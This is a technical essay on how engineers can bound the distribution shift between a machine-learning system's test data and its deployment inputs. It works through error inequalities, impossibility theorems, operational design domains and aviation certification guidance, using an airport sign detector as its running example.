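# Limiting distribution shift by analysing the task: how far a deployed system's inputs can move from its training data

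## What it means to bound a shift before deployment

Distribution shift is the difference between the data developers use to build and test a machine-learning system and the data the system receives once people use it. A distribution describes how often each possible input occurs. An engineer who has to approve a system before anyone uses it cannot measure the shift, because the data from its use does not exist yet. The engineer can, however, study the task the system will perform and try to work out how large the shift could become. If this succeeds, the result is a bound, which is a number or stated limit that the shift will not exceed.

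### Why a test score holds for one distribution only

Most deployed models are static, meaning that they stop learning before release. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, points out that such a model gives the same response to the same input every time, right or wrong. Chance enters only through the inputs. He therefore defines the probability of failure as a sum over all inputs x:

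Pr(failure) = Σ 1(x) · Pr(x)

Here 1(x) equals 1 if the model gets x wrong and 0 if it gets x right, and Pr(x) is the probability that x occurs. Changing Pr(x) changes the failure rate even if the model stays the same. Suppose a classifier gets 2% of daytime pictures and 20% of night-time pictures wrong. On a test set where 10% of the pictures were taken at night, its error rate is 3.8%. For a customer who takes half their pictures at night, it is 11%.

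More test data does not help bound a shift, because it makes estimates more precise for the test distribution but gives no information about any other. Pai calculates that 26,393 independent samples would be enough to estimate his model's error rate to within 0.012, with at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of a larger discrepancy. This guarantee applies only to the distribution the samples came from, and he makes it a condition that this distribution be representative.

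Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that the deployment distribution defines the population to which a score applies, so a description of the domain is part of any claim based on the score. Their example is California's reports of how often human drivers took over from self-driving test cars. Companies choose their own routes, vehicles and surroundings, so the rates reflect those choices as well as the quality of the driving.

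Developers build and test a system on data from a distribution P, and the deployed system receives inputs from a distribution Q. For a website that estimates the price of a home from a written description, P might cover last year's sales in one city, while Q covers whatever homes visitors will ask about next year.

The support of a distribution is the set of inputs that can occur under it. If the city's housing market has no houseboats, houseboats lie outside the support of P, and a visitor who asks about one gives the model a kind of input it was never tested on. Covariate shift changes how often inputs occur but not the right answer for each, as when students discover the website and ask mostly about studio flats, whose prices haven't changed since last year. Conditional shift changes the right answer for a given input, as when interest rates fall and the same flat sells for 10% more. A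 distribution over inputs x and answers y factors into p(x) · p(y|x), where covariate shift changes p(x) and conditional shift changes p(y|x).

Covariate shift changes the inputs, so we can detect it by counting them. Conditional shift changes the correct output for a given input, and may leave the inputs themselves unchanged, as when the descriptions of the flats look exactly as they did before. Counting inputs therefore cannot bound conditional shift.

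Machine learning ordinarily assumes that the distribution stays fixed. In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) explain why it does not. Sensors age, so the same street produces different pixels. The world also changes. The people who assembled earlier data sets for detecting road users did not foresee electric scooters, and a detector trained on those data would generally class a scooter rider as a pedestrian.

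### Where task analysis comes from

Task analysis here means a systematic description of what a system must do, for whom, with which sensors and under which conditions. The task determines much about Q before anyone collects data. In a simple example from *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019), engineers start with the requirement that a self-driving car work in the UK and derive from it the requirements for a model that classifies British road signs. The systematic methods for doing this come from fields that mostly used them for other purposes.

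The oldest method is hierarchical task analysis, which human-factors researchers developed in the 1960s to replace time-and-motion study. The earlier method suited repetitive manual work but was little use for jobs such as supervising a petrochemical plant. John Annett and K. D. Duncan published one of the founding papers of hierarchical task analysis in 1967. Annett (2003) explains in *Hierarchical Task Analysis* that the analyst starts from goals instead of actions and splits each goal into smaller operations. Every operation has an input (the circumstances that make its goal active), an action, and feedback that signals success. Operations under the same goal must not overlap, and together they must cover it completely. The analyst stops splitting when the probability of failure multiplied by its cost is acceptably small. Annett credits this rule to the 1967 paper and admits that in practice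 both quantities may be estimates.

That is meant to give a list without gaps or double entries, but it does not give frequencies. A method for working those out came from software engineering. John Musa, an engineer at AT&T Bell Labs, wanted testers to divide their time among a system's operations as customers would. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, set out a systematic way to develop an operational profile, a quantitative description of how people will use a system. In a later article for practitioners, StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, he defined it as the complete set of a system's operations with their probabilities. His example is a call-forwarding service, where the tester builds P to resemble Q by giving fax-call processing 17% of the 500 test cases, or 85.

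Musa tolerated errors in the probabilities because he thought a flawed profile was far better than none. The probabilities could come from an earlier release, the product's business case, field data or, if all else failed, reasonable estimates. This is sensible advice for dividing up testing time, but Musa's methods give only a best guess, and anyone who has to promise that a condition will make up no more than a given share of use needs an upper limit. A University of Washington lecture slide, *Operational profiles*, extends the idea to a probability density over the entire input space for the whole life of the software, which is the same thing as Q and which nobody has in advance.

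The operational design domain (ODD), an idea from automated driving, is the written set of conditions, with ranges, in which a system is meant to work. The car industry commonly accepts the definition in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which covers restrictions of place, weather, time of day and traffic. One vocabulary entry, *operational design domain*, gives the example of a feature that drives only on fully access-controlled freeways, in low-speed traffic, in fair weather and on well-maintained roads. Heyn (2022), in *Setting AI in context*, criticises the SAE definition for leaving much room for interpretation, including over how to argue that an ODD is complete. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) reports that the standard ISO 34503 requires no ODD for Level 5,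 automation that works everywhere, because the domain is unlimited.

An analyst first divides the operating conditions into classes that do not overlap, as Annett divides goals. Every input falls in exactly one of these condition classes, such as "night, rain, wet surface". The analyst then gives each class a probability, as Musa did for operations, and the result is an operational profile in the sense used from here on.

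An analyst describes weather, roads and traffic, but the model receives pixels. Abrecht and colleagues therefore distinguish the distribution of these conditions from the distribution of the model's inputs. They doubt that anyone can specify the world down to the level of pixels or determine every property that matters. To get from classes to pixels, the analyst has to assume within-class invariance, which means that inside each class the inputs and correct answers are distributed in use as they were in testing. Much of what follows depends on this assumption, and writing down the classes does not prove it.

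### A detector for "No Entry" signs

Pai's paper gives a simple example. Aircraft taxiing at an airport must keep out of areas marked by "No Entry" signs. A neural network checks each image from a forward-facing camera for the sign, and the system warns the crew if the network detects it in enough images. The pilots are still supposed to see the sign themselves, so the safety assessment rates a failure of the detector as minor.

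The published facts of the task are few:

- The aircraft taxis at no more than 30 knots, about 15.4 metres per second.
- The detector must be able to find the sign from as far as 85 metres away.
- Each decision rests on 12 images.
- The probability of missing a sign must stay below 2 in 10,000 per flight.

Pai takes the speed, the distance and the number of images from an earlier case study without repeating the derivation. A rough calculation from his other figures shows how tightly physics constrains them. He allows the pilot 3 seconds to react, during which the aircraft covers 46 metres. Braking at 6 metres per second squared takes another 20 metres. That leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, to see the sign and decide.

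The failure target, by contrast, depends on a guess about how often aircraft meet such signs in use, even before any analysis of distribution shift. The safety assessment first arrives at 4 in 10,000 per flight, then halves it on the assumption that an aircraft meets two signs on an average flight.

Pai derives the network's required performance from the target. The system confirms a sign when the network detects it in at least 6 of the 12 images, and the network may miss the sign in at most 10% of images. If misses were independent from image to image, his formula would put the probability that the system fails to confirm the sign at about 5 in 100,000, well within the target. But at a miss rate of 12.4% per image the system only just meets the target, and at 20% the same formula gives about 39 in 10,000, nearly twenty times the target.

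Suppose that rain at night pushes the miss rate to 20% (an illustrative figure, not Pai's). All 12 images come from about the same second, so they share the same rain and darkness. If more than roughly one taxi operation in twenty takes place in such conditions, those operations alone are enough to make the system fall short of its target, however well the detector does in sunshine. The true performance is probably worse, because successive images resemble one another and misses tend to occur together. Pai concedes that the independence assumption fails for real image sequences. He uses it to set the requirements and insists that engineers verify them with data that are not independent.

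### Three forms of bound

An engineer can bound the shift in this example in more than one way, and using the same word for each obscures differences that matter.

A support bound is a claim that inputs never leave a stated set. The engineer would write, "The detector operates only while the aircraft is taxiing at 30 knots or less." Pai's working assumption that the scene contains no other object that could pass for a "No Entry" sign is also a support bound. Such a bound does not limit how often each input in the set occurs, so the engineer's claim would still allow a fleet that taxis only on rainy nights.

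A frequency bound is a claim that no condition class exceeds a stated share of the inputs, such as "At most 5 in 100 taxi operations take place at night in rain." The 5 is illustrative, though the calculation above shows why an engineer might want it. A frequency bound fills the gap left by the support bound, provided that the classes capture what makes images hard. If the difficulty comes from glare off wet concrete under floodlights, and only some rainy nights have it, a limit on rainy nights gives little information about the share of images from those nights that are difficult.

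A distance bound is a claim that a stated measure of difference between P and Q is at most some number, for example that the distribution of images in service differs from that of the test images by at most 0.05 in total variation. Total variation is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any one event. At 0.05 (again illustrative), a kind of image that made up 10% of the tests could make up at most 15% in use, and the same 5-point limit applies to every other kind, including kinds nobody has thought of. Theorists like this breadth because they can use it to derive limits on error, but it also makes the bound hard to justify. An engineer can read a speed limit in a manual and count rainy nights in a weather record, but no airport document gives a total variation distance.

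### Bounding, detecting and withstanding

Other work on distribution shift has different aims, and it is easy to mistake its results for a bound.

Detection compares inputs from use with the test data and raises an alarm when they differ. It needs inputs from Q, so it can begin only after deployment. Abrecht and colleagues suggest monitoring for unseen data as one possible safeguard, and they note that the automotive safety standard ISO 21448 requires monitoring in the field, in part to check earlier risk estimates. That check requires an estimate made before monitoring begins. Waiting for failures would also be slow, because at Pai's target rate the sign detector fails about once in 5,000 taxi operations. Monitoring the inputs is quicker but may miss a conditional shift.

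Robust training tries to produce a model that performs acceptably despite shift. It changes which inputs the model gets wrong but does not change Q. For instance, a developer can train against every distribution within a chosen radius of P, a collection that statisticians call an ambiguity set. Success in training is no evidence that Q will stay within that radius, so the developer has to choose the radius from knowledge of the deployment, using a bound of the kind just described.

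That knowledge can come from different sources, even within a single example. The 30-knot limit is part of the task. Flight schedules and weather records could supply the share of taxi operations that take place on rainy nights. So far, it is an assumption that no other object at any airport looks like a "No Entry" sign. For any proposed limit on distribution shift, we can therefore ask which parts follow from the task, which rest on data, and which have to be assumed.

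## Choosing a bound that limits error

A limit on distribution shift is useful to an engineer only if it leads to a limit on errors. When every answer is either right or wrong and the right answers stay fixed, the change in error rate between P and Q equals the change in probability of the set of inputs that the model gets wrong, as Mohri notes in the lecture slides *Adaptation Theory and Algorithms*. If that set has a probability of 0.1% under P and 3% under Q, the error rate rises from 0.1% to 3%, whatever happens to the other inputs.

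For a model that reads images, nobody can draw the boundary of that region. Testing gives the region's probability under P but not its location, so the engineer has to work out how much probability a shift could add to any region that is equally probable under P. The answer depends on how the engineer measures the shift.

### Four inequalities

The loss on input x, ℓ(x), is a number from 0 (right) to 1 (wrong), and e(P) and e(Q) are the average losses under the distributions P and Q. We assume for now that the right answer for each input does not change, so ℓ is the same function in testing and in use.

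The density ratio Q(x)/P(x) is how many times more probable x is in use than in testing. If it never exceeds M, then

e(Q) = Σ Q(x) · ℓ(x) ≤ Σ M · P(x) · ℓ(x) = M · e(P)

Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, gives the same result in terms of the inverse ratio.

Total variation (TV) leads to a sum instead of a product:

e(Q) − e(P) = Σ [Q(x) − P(x)] · ℓ(x) ≤ TV(P, Q)

The middle expression is largest when the model is wrong on exactly the inputs that become more probable. The total increase in their probability is the total variation.

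The chi-square divergence, χ² = Σ [Q(x) − P(x)]² / P(x), is the average squared distance of the density ratio from 1. The differences Q(x) − P(x) add up to zero, so subtracting the constant e(P) from every loss leaves the sum unchanged. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

e(Q) − e(P) = Σ [Q(x) − P(x)] · [ℓ(x) − e(P)] ≤ √(χ² · variance of ℓ under P)

For answers that are simply right or wrong, the variance is e(P) · [1 − e(P)].

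The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is KL(Q, P) = Σ Q(x) · ln[Q(x)/P(x)]. Merging inputs into groups can never increase it. If we merge them into two groups, the inputs that the model gets wrong and the inputs that it gets right, we obtain

kl(e(Q), e(P)) = e(Q) · ln[e(Q)/e(P)] + [1 − e(Q)] · ln[(1 − e(Q))/(1 − e(P))] ≤ KL(Q, P)

We can then numerically find the largest e(Q) that satisfies the inequality. The argument also covers losses between 0 and 1 if we replace each loss with a coin toss that comes up "wrong" with probability ℓ(x).

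All four inequalities fail under conditional shift, because the loss on a given input then changes too. In lecture slides on transfer learning, Tian (2024) handles this by adding a term to the total variation bound for the average change in the labelling rule over the training distribution. The size of that change has to come from knowledge of the task. If 3% of the training inputs now have a different right answer, the guarantee gets worse by 3 percentage points.

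### The same shift through all four

Suppose that "night and rain" makes up 1% of the test inputs and rises to 5% in use, while everything else falls from 99% to 95%. The mix of inputs within each of these two classes stays the same. The table gives the guarantee for two models, with error rates of 0.1% and 10% under P.

| Measure of shift | Size of this shift | Guarantee if error under P is 0.1% | Guarantee if error under P is 10% |
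|---|---|---|---|
| Density ratio | 5 | 0.5% | 50% |
| Chi-square | 0.16 | 1.4% | 22% |
| Kullback–Leibler | 0.041 | 2.0% | 20% |
| Total variation | 0.04 | 4.1% | 14% |

For the better model, the density ratio gives a guarantee eight times as strong as total variation does. No stronger guarantee is possible without further information. If all the errors fall in "night and rain", the model gets 10% of that class wrong, because 10% of 1% is 0.1%. In use, the class makes up 5% of the inputs, so the error rate is 10% of 5%, or 0.5%, which exactly equals the guarantee. If the errors were spread evenly over all inputs, the rate would stay at 0.1%.

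The larger figures cannot be lowered without more information about the shift, because for each of the other three measures there is a distribution, no further from P than the stated amount, whose error rate equals the figure in the table. A total variation of 0.04, for example, allows a shift that moves 4 percentage points of probability onto inputs that the model gets wrong. The actual shift does not do this, but an engineer who records only "0.04" loses the information that rules it out.

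Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2025), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, explain the ranking more generally. They calculate how fast the worst-case cost grows as an ambiguity set expands around P. For chi-square, KL and other smooth divergences, the growth is proportional to the standard deviation of the cost. For total variation it is proportional to the full range between the best and worst cost. When errors are rare these are very different quantities: at an error rate of 0.1% the standard deviation is about 0.03, while the range is 1. (Their formula for total variation contains a factor of one half because they sum the absolute differences, which gives twice the total variation as defined here.)

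If the density ratio is at most M, the worst-case expected loss is the average loss over the 1/M of the test distribution where loss is highest. In finance, this average is called the conditional value at risk. Here M is 5, so the average is over the worst fifth of the test inputs. That fifth contains all the errors, so the worst-case error rate is again 0.1% / 20% = 0.5%.

The ranking reverses for the model with a 10% error rate. Multiplying by 5 gives a useless bound of 50%, although the true worst case is 13.6%, which occurs when the model gets every "night and rain" input wrong. Ben-David similarly notes in his slides that the ratio bound may become meaningless when no available model can get below some positive error rate. In this example, the density ratio and total variation give the same guarantee at an error rate of 1%, with the ratio better below that rate and total variation better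 above it.

A ratio bound also multiplies any uncertainty in the test result. The earlier calculation for Pai's airport sign detector allowed a margin of 0.012 around the measured error rate, and a density ratio of 5 would turn that into 0.06. An engineer who relies on the ratio therefore needs a large test set as well as a good model. Alternatively, they can reduce the ratio by putting more of the rare class into the test data. If 5% of the test inputs came from "night and rain", a rise to 5% in use would not be a shift from the test data.

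When using KL, it is better to solve the binary inequality directly than to use Pinsker's inequality, a common shortcut that limits total variation to √(KL/2). In this example, Pinsker's inequality gives a limit of 0.14 and a guarantee of 14.5%, compared with 2.0% from solving the binary inequality.

### Distances that take account of similarity

If Q gives positive probability to even one input that has zero probability under P, the density ratio, chi-square and KL all become infinite. Total variation stays finite, but under it a slightly darker street and a completely unfamiliar scene count as equally new. The Wasserstein distance accounts for similarity because it is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn P into Q.

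Suppose the loss changes by at most L for each unit of distance between inputs. Carrying an input a distance d then raises its loss by at most L · d, and averaging over everything carried gives

e(Q) ≤ e(P) + L · W(P, Q)

L, the steepest slope of the loss, is hard to obtain. A loss that counts answers as right or wrong jumps from 0 to 1 wherever the model starts to get the answer wrong, so it has no finite L. An engineer can substitute a smoother loss that is never smaller than the original, but still needs to know its steepest slope. Gotoh and colleagues' formula for the Wasserstein case uses the steepest slope from any data point to any other possible input, so a single steep place determines the figure for the whole model.

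Distance between images may also have little to do with difficulty. Slightly dimming a whole photograph may do no harm, even though it changes every pixel. Painting over a few letters on a sign may change the right answer with far fewer pixels altered.

A different approach is to consider fewer regions. Total variation looks for the largest change in probability over every possible region, including regions that no sensible model would treat differently. Between 2006 and 2010 Shai Ben-David, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, and several co-workers developed a bound that considers only some of them. It starts from a family H of classifiers and looks at the regions where two members of H disagree. Let A be the largest change in the probability of such a region between P and Q. In the form given by Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory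 of deep learning, every classifier h in H satisfies

e(Q) ≤ e(P) + A + λ

Here λ is the smallest sum of error rates under P and Q that any single member of H achieves.

The proof compares h with the member that achieves this smallest total, h*:

- When h is wrong under Q, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. The error of h under Q is therefore at most the error of h* under Q plus the probability of disagreement under Q.
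- By the definition of A, the probability of disagreement under Q is at most A more than under P.
- When h and h* disagree under P on a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong, so the probability of disagreement is at most the sum of their errors under P.

Adding these up gives the bound, with the two errors of h* forming λ.

A is easier to estimate than total variation. Unlabelled inputs from P and Q are enough, and the number required depends on how flexible the family H is. But λ contains an error rate under Q, and calculating that requires right answers from Q, however many unlabelled photographs from the new airport are available. *Domain Adaptation* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2009) extends this kind of distance to arbitrary loss functions, but its bound also has a term that depends on the right answers under both distributions.

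Before deployment the engineer has no inputs from Q either, so both terms have to come from somewhere other than data.

### Two worlds with the same training data

A better theorem could not close this gap. To see why, suppose that 10% of the images a deployed system receives at some airport show an illuminated red panel, and that no training or test image shows one.

1. Imagine two worlds. In one, the panel means "No Entry". In the other, it advertises a car-hire firm. Every other image has the same right answer in both worlds.
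2. The developers' data contain no panels, so the data are identical in the two worlds. The developers train the same network and measure the same test score.
3. Shown a panel, the network gives the same answer in both worlds. That answer is right in one and wrong in the other.
4. The network's error rates on panels in the two worlds therefore add up to 100%. Panels make up 10% of all images, so they contribute 10 percentage points of error across the two worlds.
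5. In at least one world, the network gets at least 5% of its images wrong, even if it made no mistakes in testing.

Zhao proves the general statement with a similar argument. If Q gives positive probability to a region where P gives none, and nothing constrains the right answers there, no method that learns only from P can guarantee low error in both worlds. By the calculation above, it cannot guarantee an error below half the probability Q gives that region. Assuming covariate shift does not help, because the assumption holds in both worlds. In each, the same rule determines the right answers in training and in use.

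Task analysis can rule out one of the worlds when data from P cannot, because it can supply a document defining what red panels mean.

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved stronger results in which the learner also receives unlabelled inputs from Q. They considered yes-or-no classification under three assumptions: that A is small, that λ is small, and that the shift is a covariate shift. Earlier work had shown that a small A together with a small λ is enough for learning. They showed that covariate shift cannot replace either of them:

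- Covariate shift and a small λ are not enough without a small A. This result requires that H contain, on some part of the input space, more than two classifiers nested inside one another, as "yes below 0.3" lies inside "yes below 0.4".
- Covariate shift and a small A are not enough without a small λ. This result requires that the flexibility of H, measured by its VC dimension (the largest number of inputs that its members can label in every possible way), be much smaller than the number of possible inputs.

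In both cases, for every learning method and sample size, there is a rule for the right answers under which the method has at least a 50% chance of getting at least half of the deployment inputs wrong, an error rate no better than a coin flip's.

A simple version of their construction uses numbers between 0 and 1. All training inputs are odd thousandths (0.001, 0.003 and so on), and their right answer is "no". All deployment inputs are even thousandths, and their right answer is either always "no" or always "yes". Each classifier in H answers "yes" below some threshold. The shares of the two distributions that fall in any interval differ by at most about 0.2 percentage points, so A is tiny. But no training input occurs in deployment, and the data fit both possible answers for deployment equally well.

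This is consistent with the total variation inequality. The two distributions have no inputs in common, so their total variation is 1, and the inequality allows any error rate. The example shows that a small A means little by itself, so an engineer who reports that two data sets are "close" has to say which regions the comparison covered.

Developers often try to correct for a shift by giving more weight to training examples that resemble the deployment inputs. Ben-David and colleagues show that this can increase error. Suppose training inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the right answer is "yes" except between 0.7 and 0.9, where it is "no". The deployment inputs all lie between 0.9 and 1. Without reweighting, a threshold model sets its threshold at 0.7 and answers "no" to every deployment input. With reweighting, it answers "yes" to all of them. Under covariate shift, where the right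 answers stay the same, reweighting cuts the error rate from 100% to 0%, but if the right answer above 0.9 has changed to "no", reweighting raises it from 0% to 100%. The labelled training data and the unlabelled deployment inputs are identical in the two cases, so the developer cannot tell from them which case applies.

Even a tight limit on the density ratio does not always make learning feasible. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, assumed covariate shift and also assumed that the learner knows a simple family containing a perfect classifier for Q. They proved that the required number of examples still grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. Ben-David's slides give the precise conditions. The density ratio is at most 2 and the family has a VC dimension of 1. For an error rate of at most ε, with a probability of failure of at most δ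 (where ε + δ is less than one half), the labelled and unlabelled examples together must number at least

√([1 − 2(ε + δ)] · number of possible inputs)

With ε and δ both at 0.1 and a trillion possible inputs, that is about 775,000 examples. Ben-David and Urner also describe settings in which a total of roughly this size is enough and most of the examples can be unlabelled ones from Q. Unlabelled examples are easier to collect than labelled ones, but an engineer does not have any from Q before release.

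Ben-David and Urner's theorem is consistent with the first inequality above, which guarantees that if the density ratio is at most 2, a model's error in deployment is at most twice its error under P. The theorem rules out a method that reliably finds a good model from few examples under these assumptions. If an engineer already has a fixed model and has measured its error under P, the inequality holds however many possible inputs there are, but the engineer still has to justify the bound of 2 on the density ratio.

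### Why the bound is about condition classes

Nobody can justify that 2 by comparing raw images. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, with 256 levels for each of three colours, can take about 10^7398 different values, so two large samples of photographs will almost never share an image, even if they come from the same camera on the same day. A direct comparison would then give a total variation of 1 when the true value is 0. Ben-David and colleagues also point out that if the same input hardly ever occurs in both samples, any correct answers in the two samples are compatible with covariate shift, so the data cannot refute that assumption.

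More sophisticated methods exist, but they tend to give a lower bound on the shift, and a safety guarantee needs an upper bound. *An Upper Bound for the Distribution Overlap Index and Its Applications* (Fu, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2022) uses samples to compute an upper bound on the overlap between two distributions. Overlap equals 1 minus total variation, so this gives a lower bound on the total variation. The paper uses the result to detect shifts and to show that a model's accuracy must be below some level. A lower bound is easier to establish because a single difference is enough. If one kind of image makes up 2% of one distribution and 9% of the other, the total variation is at least 0.07. To show that it is at most 0.07, one would have to check every other kind of image.

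Measures based on similarity have a different problem, because in high dimensions almost all points are far from each other. Covering a cube with sides of length 1, so that every location is within 0.1 of a sample point in each coordinate, takes at least 5 points in one dimension, about 10 million in ten dimensions and 95 trillion in twenty. Even two samples from the same distribution therefore look far apart. Ben-David's slides give a guarantee for a method that labels each new input the same as the most similar training example. Part of the guarantee shrinks with more data, in proportion to m^(−1/(d+1)), where m is the number of training examples and d is the number of dimensions. Halving that part takes 8 times as many examples in two dimensions and about 2 million times as many in twenty.

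Real photographs fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images, and a neural network can summarise each one in far fewer numbers, which makes some distances easier to estimate. However, a small distance between summaries does not guarantee a small error under Q, because a summary can discard exactly what separates a difficult image from an easy one. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet Des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a counterexample in which the summaries match across the two distributions and the error under P is small, but the model still fails under Q.

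Condition classes avoid the problem of dimension by replacing the input with a short description. Let p(k) be the share of class k in the test data and q(k) its share in use. Under within-class invariance, inputs inside a class have the same distribution in both, so for every input x in class k

Q(x) / P(x) = q(k) / p(k)

The largest ratio between class shares is then the largest density ratio between the full distributions of images. Total variation, chi-square and KL are also the same for the class shares as for the full distributions, so the "night and rain" example needed only four percentages.

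Class shares are also much easier to estimate. With K classes and n independent observations, the total variation distance between the estimated and true shares is at most ½ · √(K/n) on average. For 100 classes and a million observations, this bound is half a percentage point. More importantly, an engineer with weather and traffic records may be able to limit q(k) before the system receives any inputs.

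If the test report gives an error rate e(k) for each class, the engineer can weight these rates by the shares in use, as in the earlier example of daytime and night-time pictures, and do better than any of the four inequalities:

e(Q) = Σ q(k) · e(k)

Suppose the model gets 4% of "night and rain" inputs wrong and about 0.06% of everything else, which again makes 0.1% overall under P. When "night and rain" rises to 5% of inputs, the error rate is 0.26%, roughly half the limit that the density ratio guarantees. That limit is higher because it covers the case where all errors fall in the growing class. Using separate error rates requires enough test inputs in every class, however, and rare classes usually have too few. For a class with no test inputs, the density ratio is infinite and e(k) is unknown, which is the same problem as with the red panel.

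All of this depends on within-class invariance. Without it, a distance between class shares is only a lower limit on the distance between the full distributions, because merging inputs into classes can hide differences but never create them. If more of the rainy nights bring glare, as in the earlier example, the class shares may match exactly while the error rate rises. An engineer needs a separate allowance for such failures, and another for the choice of radius when they have to rely on a distance.

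A bound over classes also needs a term for inputs that belong to no listed class. Suppose these have a probability of at most r in use, and that the density ratio is at most M for everything on the list. The worst case is that the model gets every unlisted input wrong, so

e(Q) ≤ M · e(P) + r

If M is 5, the error rate under P is 0.1% and r is 0.2%, the deployed system's error rate is guaranteed to be at most 5 × 0.1% + 0.2% = 0.7%. Improving the model reduces only the first term, since r depends on how complete the list of conditions is.

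## Listing the operating conditions and their physical limits

Engineers can list most of the condition classes before the system is deployed. They start from the system's purpose and work down to the properties of individual inputs. Aviation regulators have described this method in some detail because they have to approve a system before it flies.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approves aircraft systems in Europe. Its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (Issue 2, 2024) sets objectives for developers of systems that assist people (Level 1) or work with them as a team (Level 2). The paper covers only models that stop learning before approval.

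### From the mission to the inputs

The procedure below follows EASA's objectives where they exist and uses Pai's airport sign detector as the example.

1. Describe the mission and the users. EASA asks developers to list everyone who will interact with the system, with their roles, their training and the goals they pursue. A concept of operations then describes how these people will use the system, including scenarios in which it does not work properly. The sign detector's users are pilots taxiing between a runway and a parking position. If some airlines leave the detector on while a tractor tows the aircraft, the engineers need to find out at this stage.
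2. Split the task into operations, as in Annett's method, until it is clear which component performs each one. In the sign detector, the neural network only checks single images, and ordinary software does the rest.
3. Trace each operation to the inputs it produces. As the aircraft taxis straight towards a sign, the sign grows from image to image. After a turn, it enters the picture from the side. An aircraft waiting in a queue produces hundreds of almost identical images of the tail in front.
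4. Name the factors that alter those inputs. Light travels from the sun or a floodlight to the sign, then through rain or fog and the lens to the sensor, and software processes the result. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, recommend mapping the whole path of the signal, because anything along it can change the data. This brings up factors that a description of the airport would omit, such as blur from a vibrating camera.
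5. Set a range for each factor, and note where one range depends on another. Fog thick enough to hide a sign at 85 metres, for instance, rarely comes with a strong wind.
6. Record the evidence for each range, together with the facts that would invalidate it. EASA wants subject-matter experts to review the factors, their ranges and their interdependencies. They can do this properly only if they see where each number came from.

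EASA uses two terms for what the car industry calls an ODD. "Operational domain" covers the conditions for the whole system, while "operational design domain" covers only those for the component that contains the learned model. Developers have to trace the factors in the component's domain back to the system's domain where they correspond, but the ranges may differ. For example, an aircraft may taxi in fog even though the detector's domain excludes it. The system then needs another way to handle fog, such as a message telling the crew that the detector is off. Occasionally a component's range is wider than the system's, because training on a wider range of brightness, for example, can improve the model's performance within the system's range.

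None of this is binding yet. EASA published its first proposed rules on trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 (Czech CAA, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and apply the general framework to each area of aviation. The comment period on the first proposal ended in March 2026, but as of September EASA had published neither its responses nor the second proposal (AVweb, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, 2026). In June 2026 EASA released a new concept paper that extends to systems with more autonomy and to reinforcement learning, so developers should check the 2024 objectives against it.

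### Organising the list

A list that grows out of one team's discussions will reflect what that team happened to think of. The road standard ISO 34503 offers a checklist in the form of a taxonomy. As Werner and colleagues describe it, the taxonomy has three top-level groups:

- Scenery covers whatever stays in place, such as roads, junctions and signs.
- Environmental conditions cover weather and light, and also less obvious matters such as the connection to outside infrastructure.
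- Dynamic elements cover other road users and the vehicle itself, including anything that limits its own performance.

For a learned component, Werner and colleagues add a fourth group for influences from the rest of the system, such as the sensor and the software that prepares its data. They also add columns for the expected distribution of each factor and for the sensor that supplies it.

In the standard's table format, each row lists a factor and its values and marks them "include" or "exclude". Including two values also includes their combination, so an engineer who includes rain in one row and night in another has promised that the system works on rainy nights. If a row excludes a condition, nobody may operate the system in it. A factor that appears in no row, such as glare that someone forgot to list, counts as having no effect on the system, and the engineers then have to validate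 that assumption.

Werner and colleagues apply the format to a system that warns pilots of an impending mid-air collision. Their 37-row table includes altitudes from 10,000 to 66,000 feet and horizontal speeds up to 600 knots. One row excludes adverse weather but does not specify how severe the weather has to be. This exclusion is hard to act on because an aircraft can fly into a storm its crew did not expect. The system will then receive inputs from the excluded conditions unless something detects the storm and switches the system off, in which case the pilots would have to do without its warnings.

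### Inputs that do not fit the list

Even with a careful list of operating conditions, a system can receive data that the list's writers did not intend. In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) sort the possible cases into categories, as part of work on an industry standard. Their example is a component used during take-off. Its specification covers speeds from Mach 0 to Mach 0.4 (Mach 1 is the speed of sound) and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. They assume there is too little data from airports below sea level, so they restrict the component's model to altitudes of 0 feet and above.

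| Category | Meaning | Example for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Inside the domain and correct | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 feet |
| Edge case | Exactly one factor at the end of its range | Mach 0.1 at sea level |
| Feasible corner case | Several factors at the ends of their ranges, in a combination the system must handle | Mach 0.4 at sea level |
| Infeasible corner case | Several factors at the ends of their ranges, in a combination outside the domain | Mach 0 at 15,000 feet, where no runway exists |
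| Outlier | Outside the domain | Mach 0.5 at sea level |
| Inlier | Inside the domain only because of a data error | 20,000 feet recorded as 2,000 feet |
| Novelty | Inside every listed range, but outside the domain once the list includes a missing factor | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 feet in unusually warm air |

The outlier in the table may be an ordinary take-off. Kaakai and colleagues point out that heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 before they leave the take-off phase. Unless the manufacturer sells the component only for other aircraft, the range in use extends to Mach 0.5, and the support bound has to cover it regardless of the specified range.

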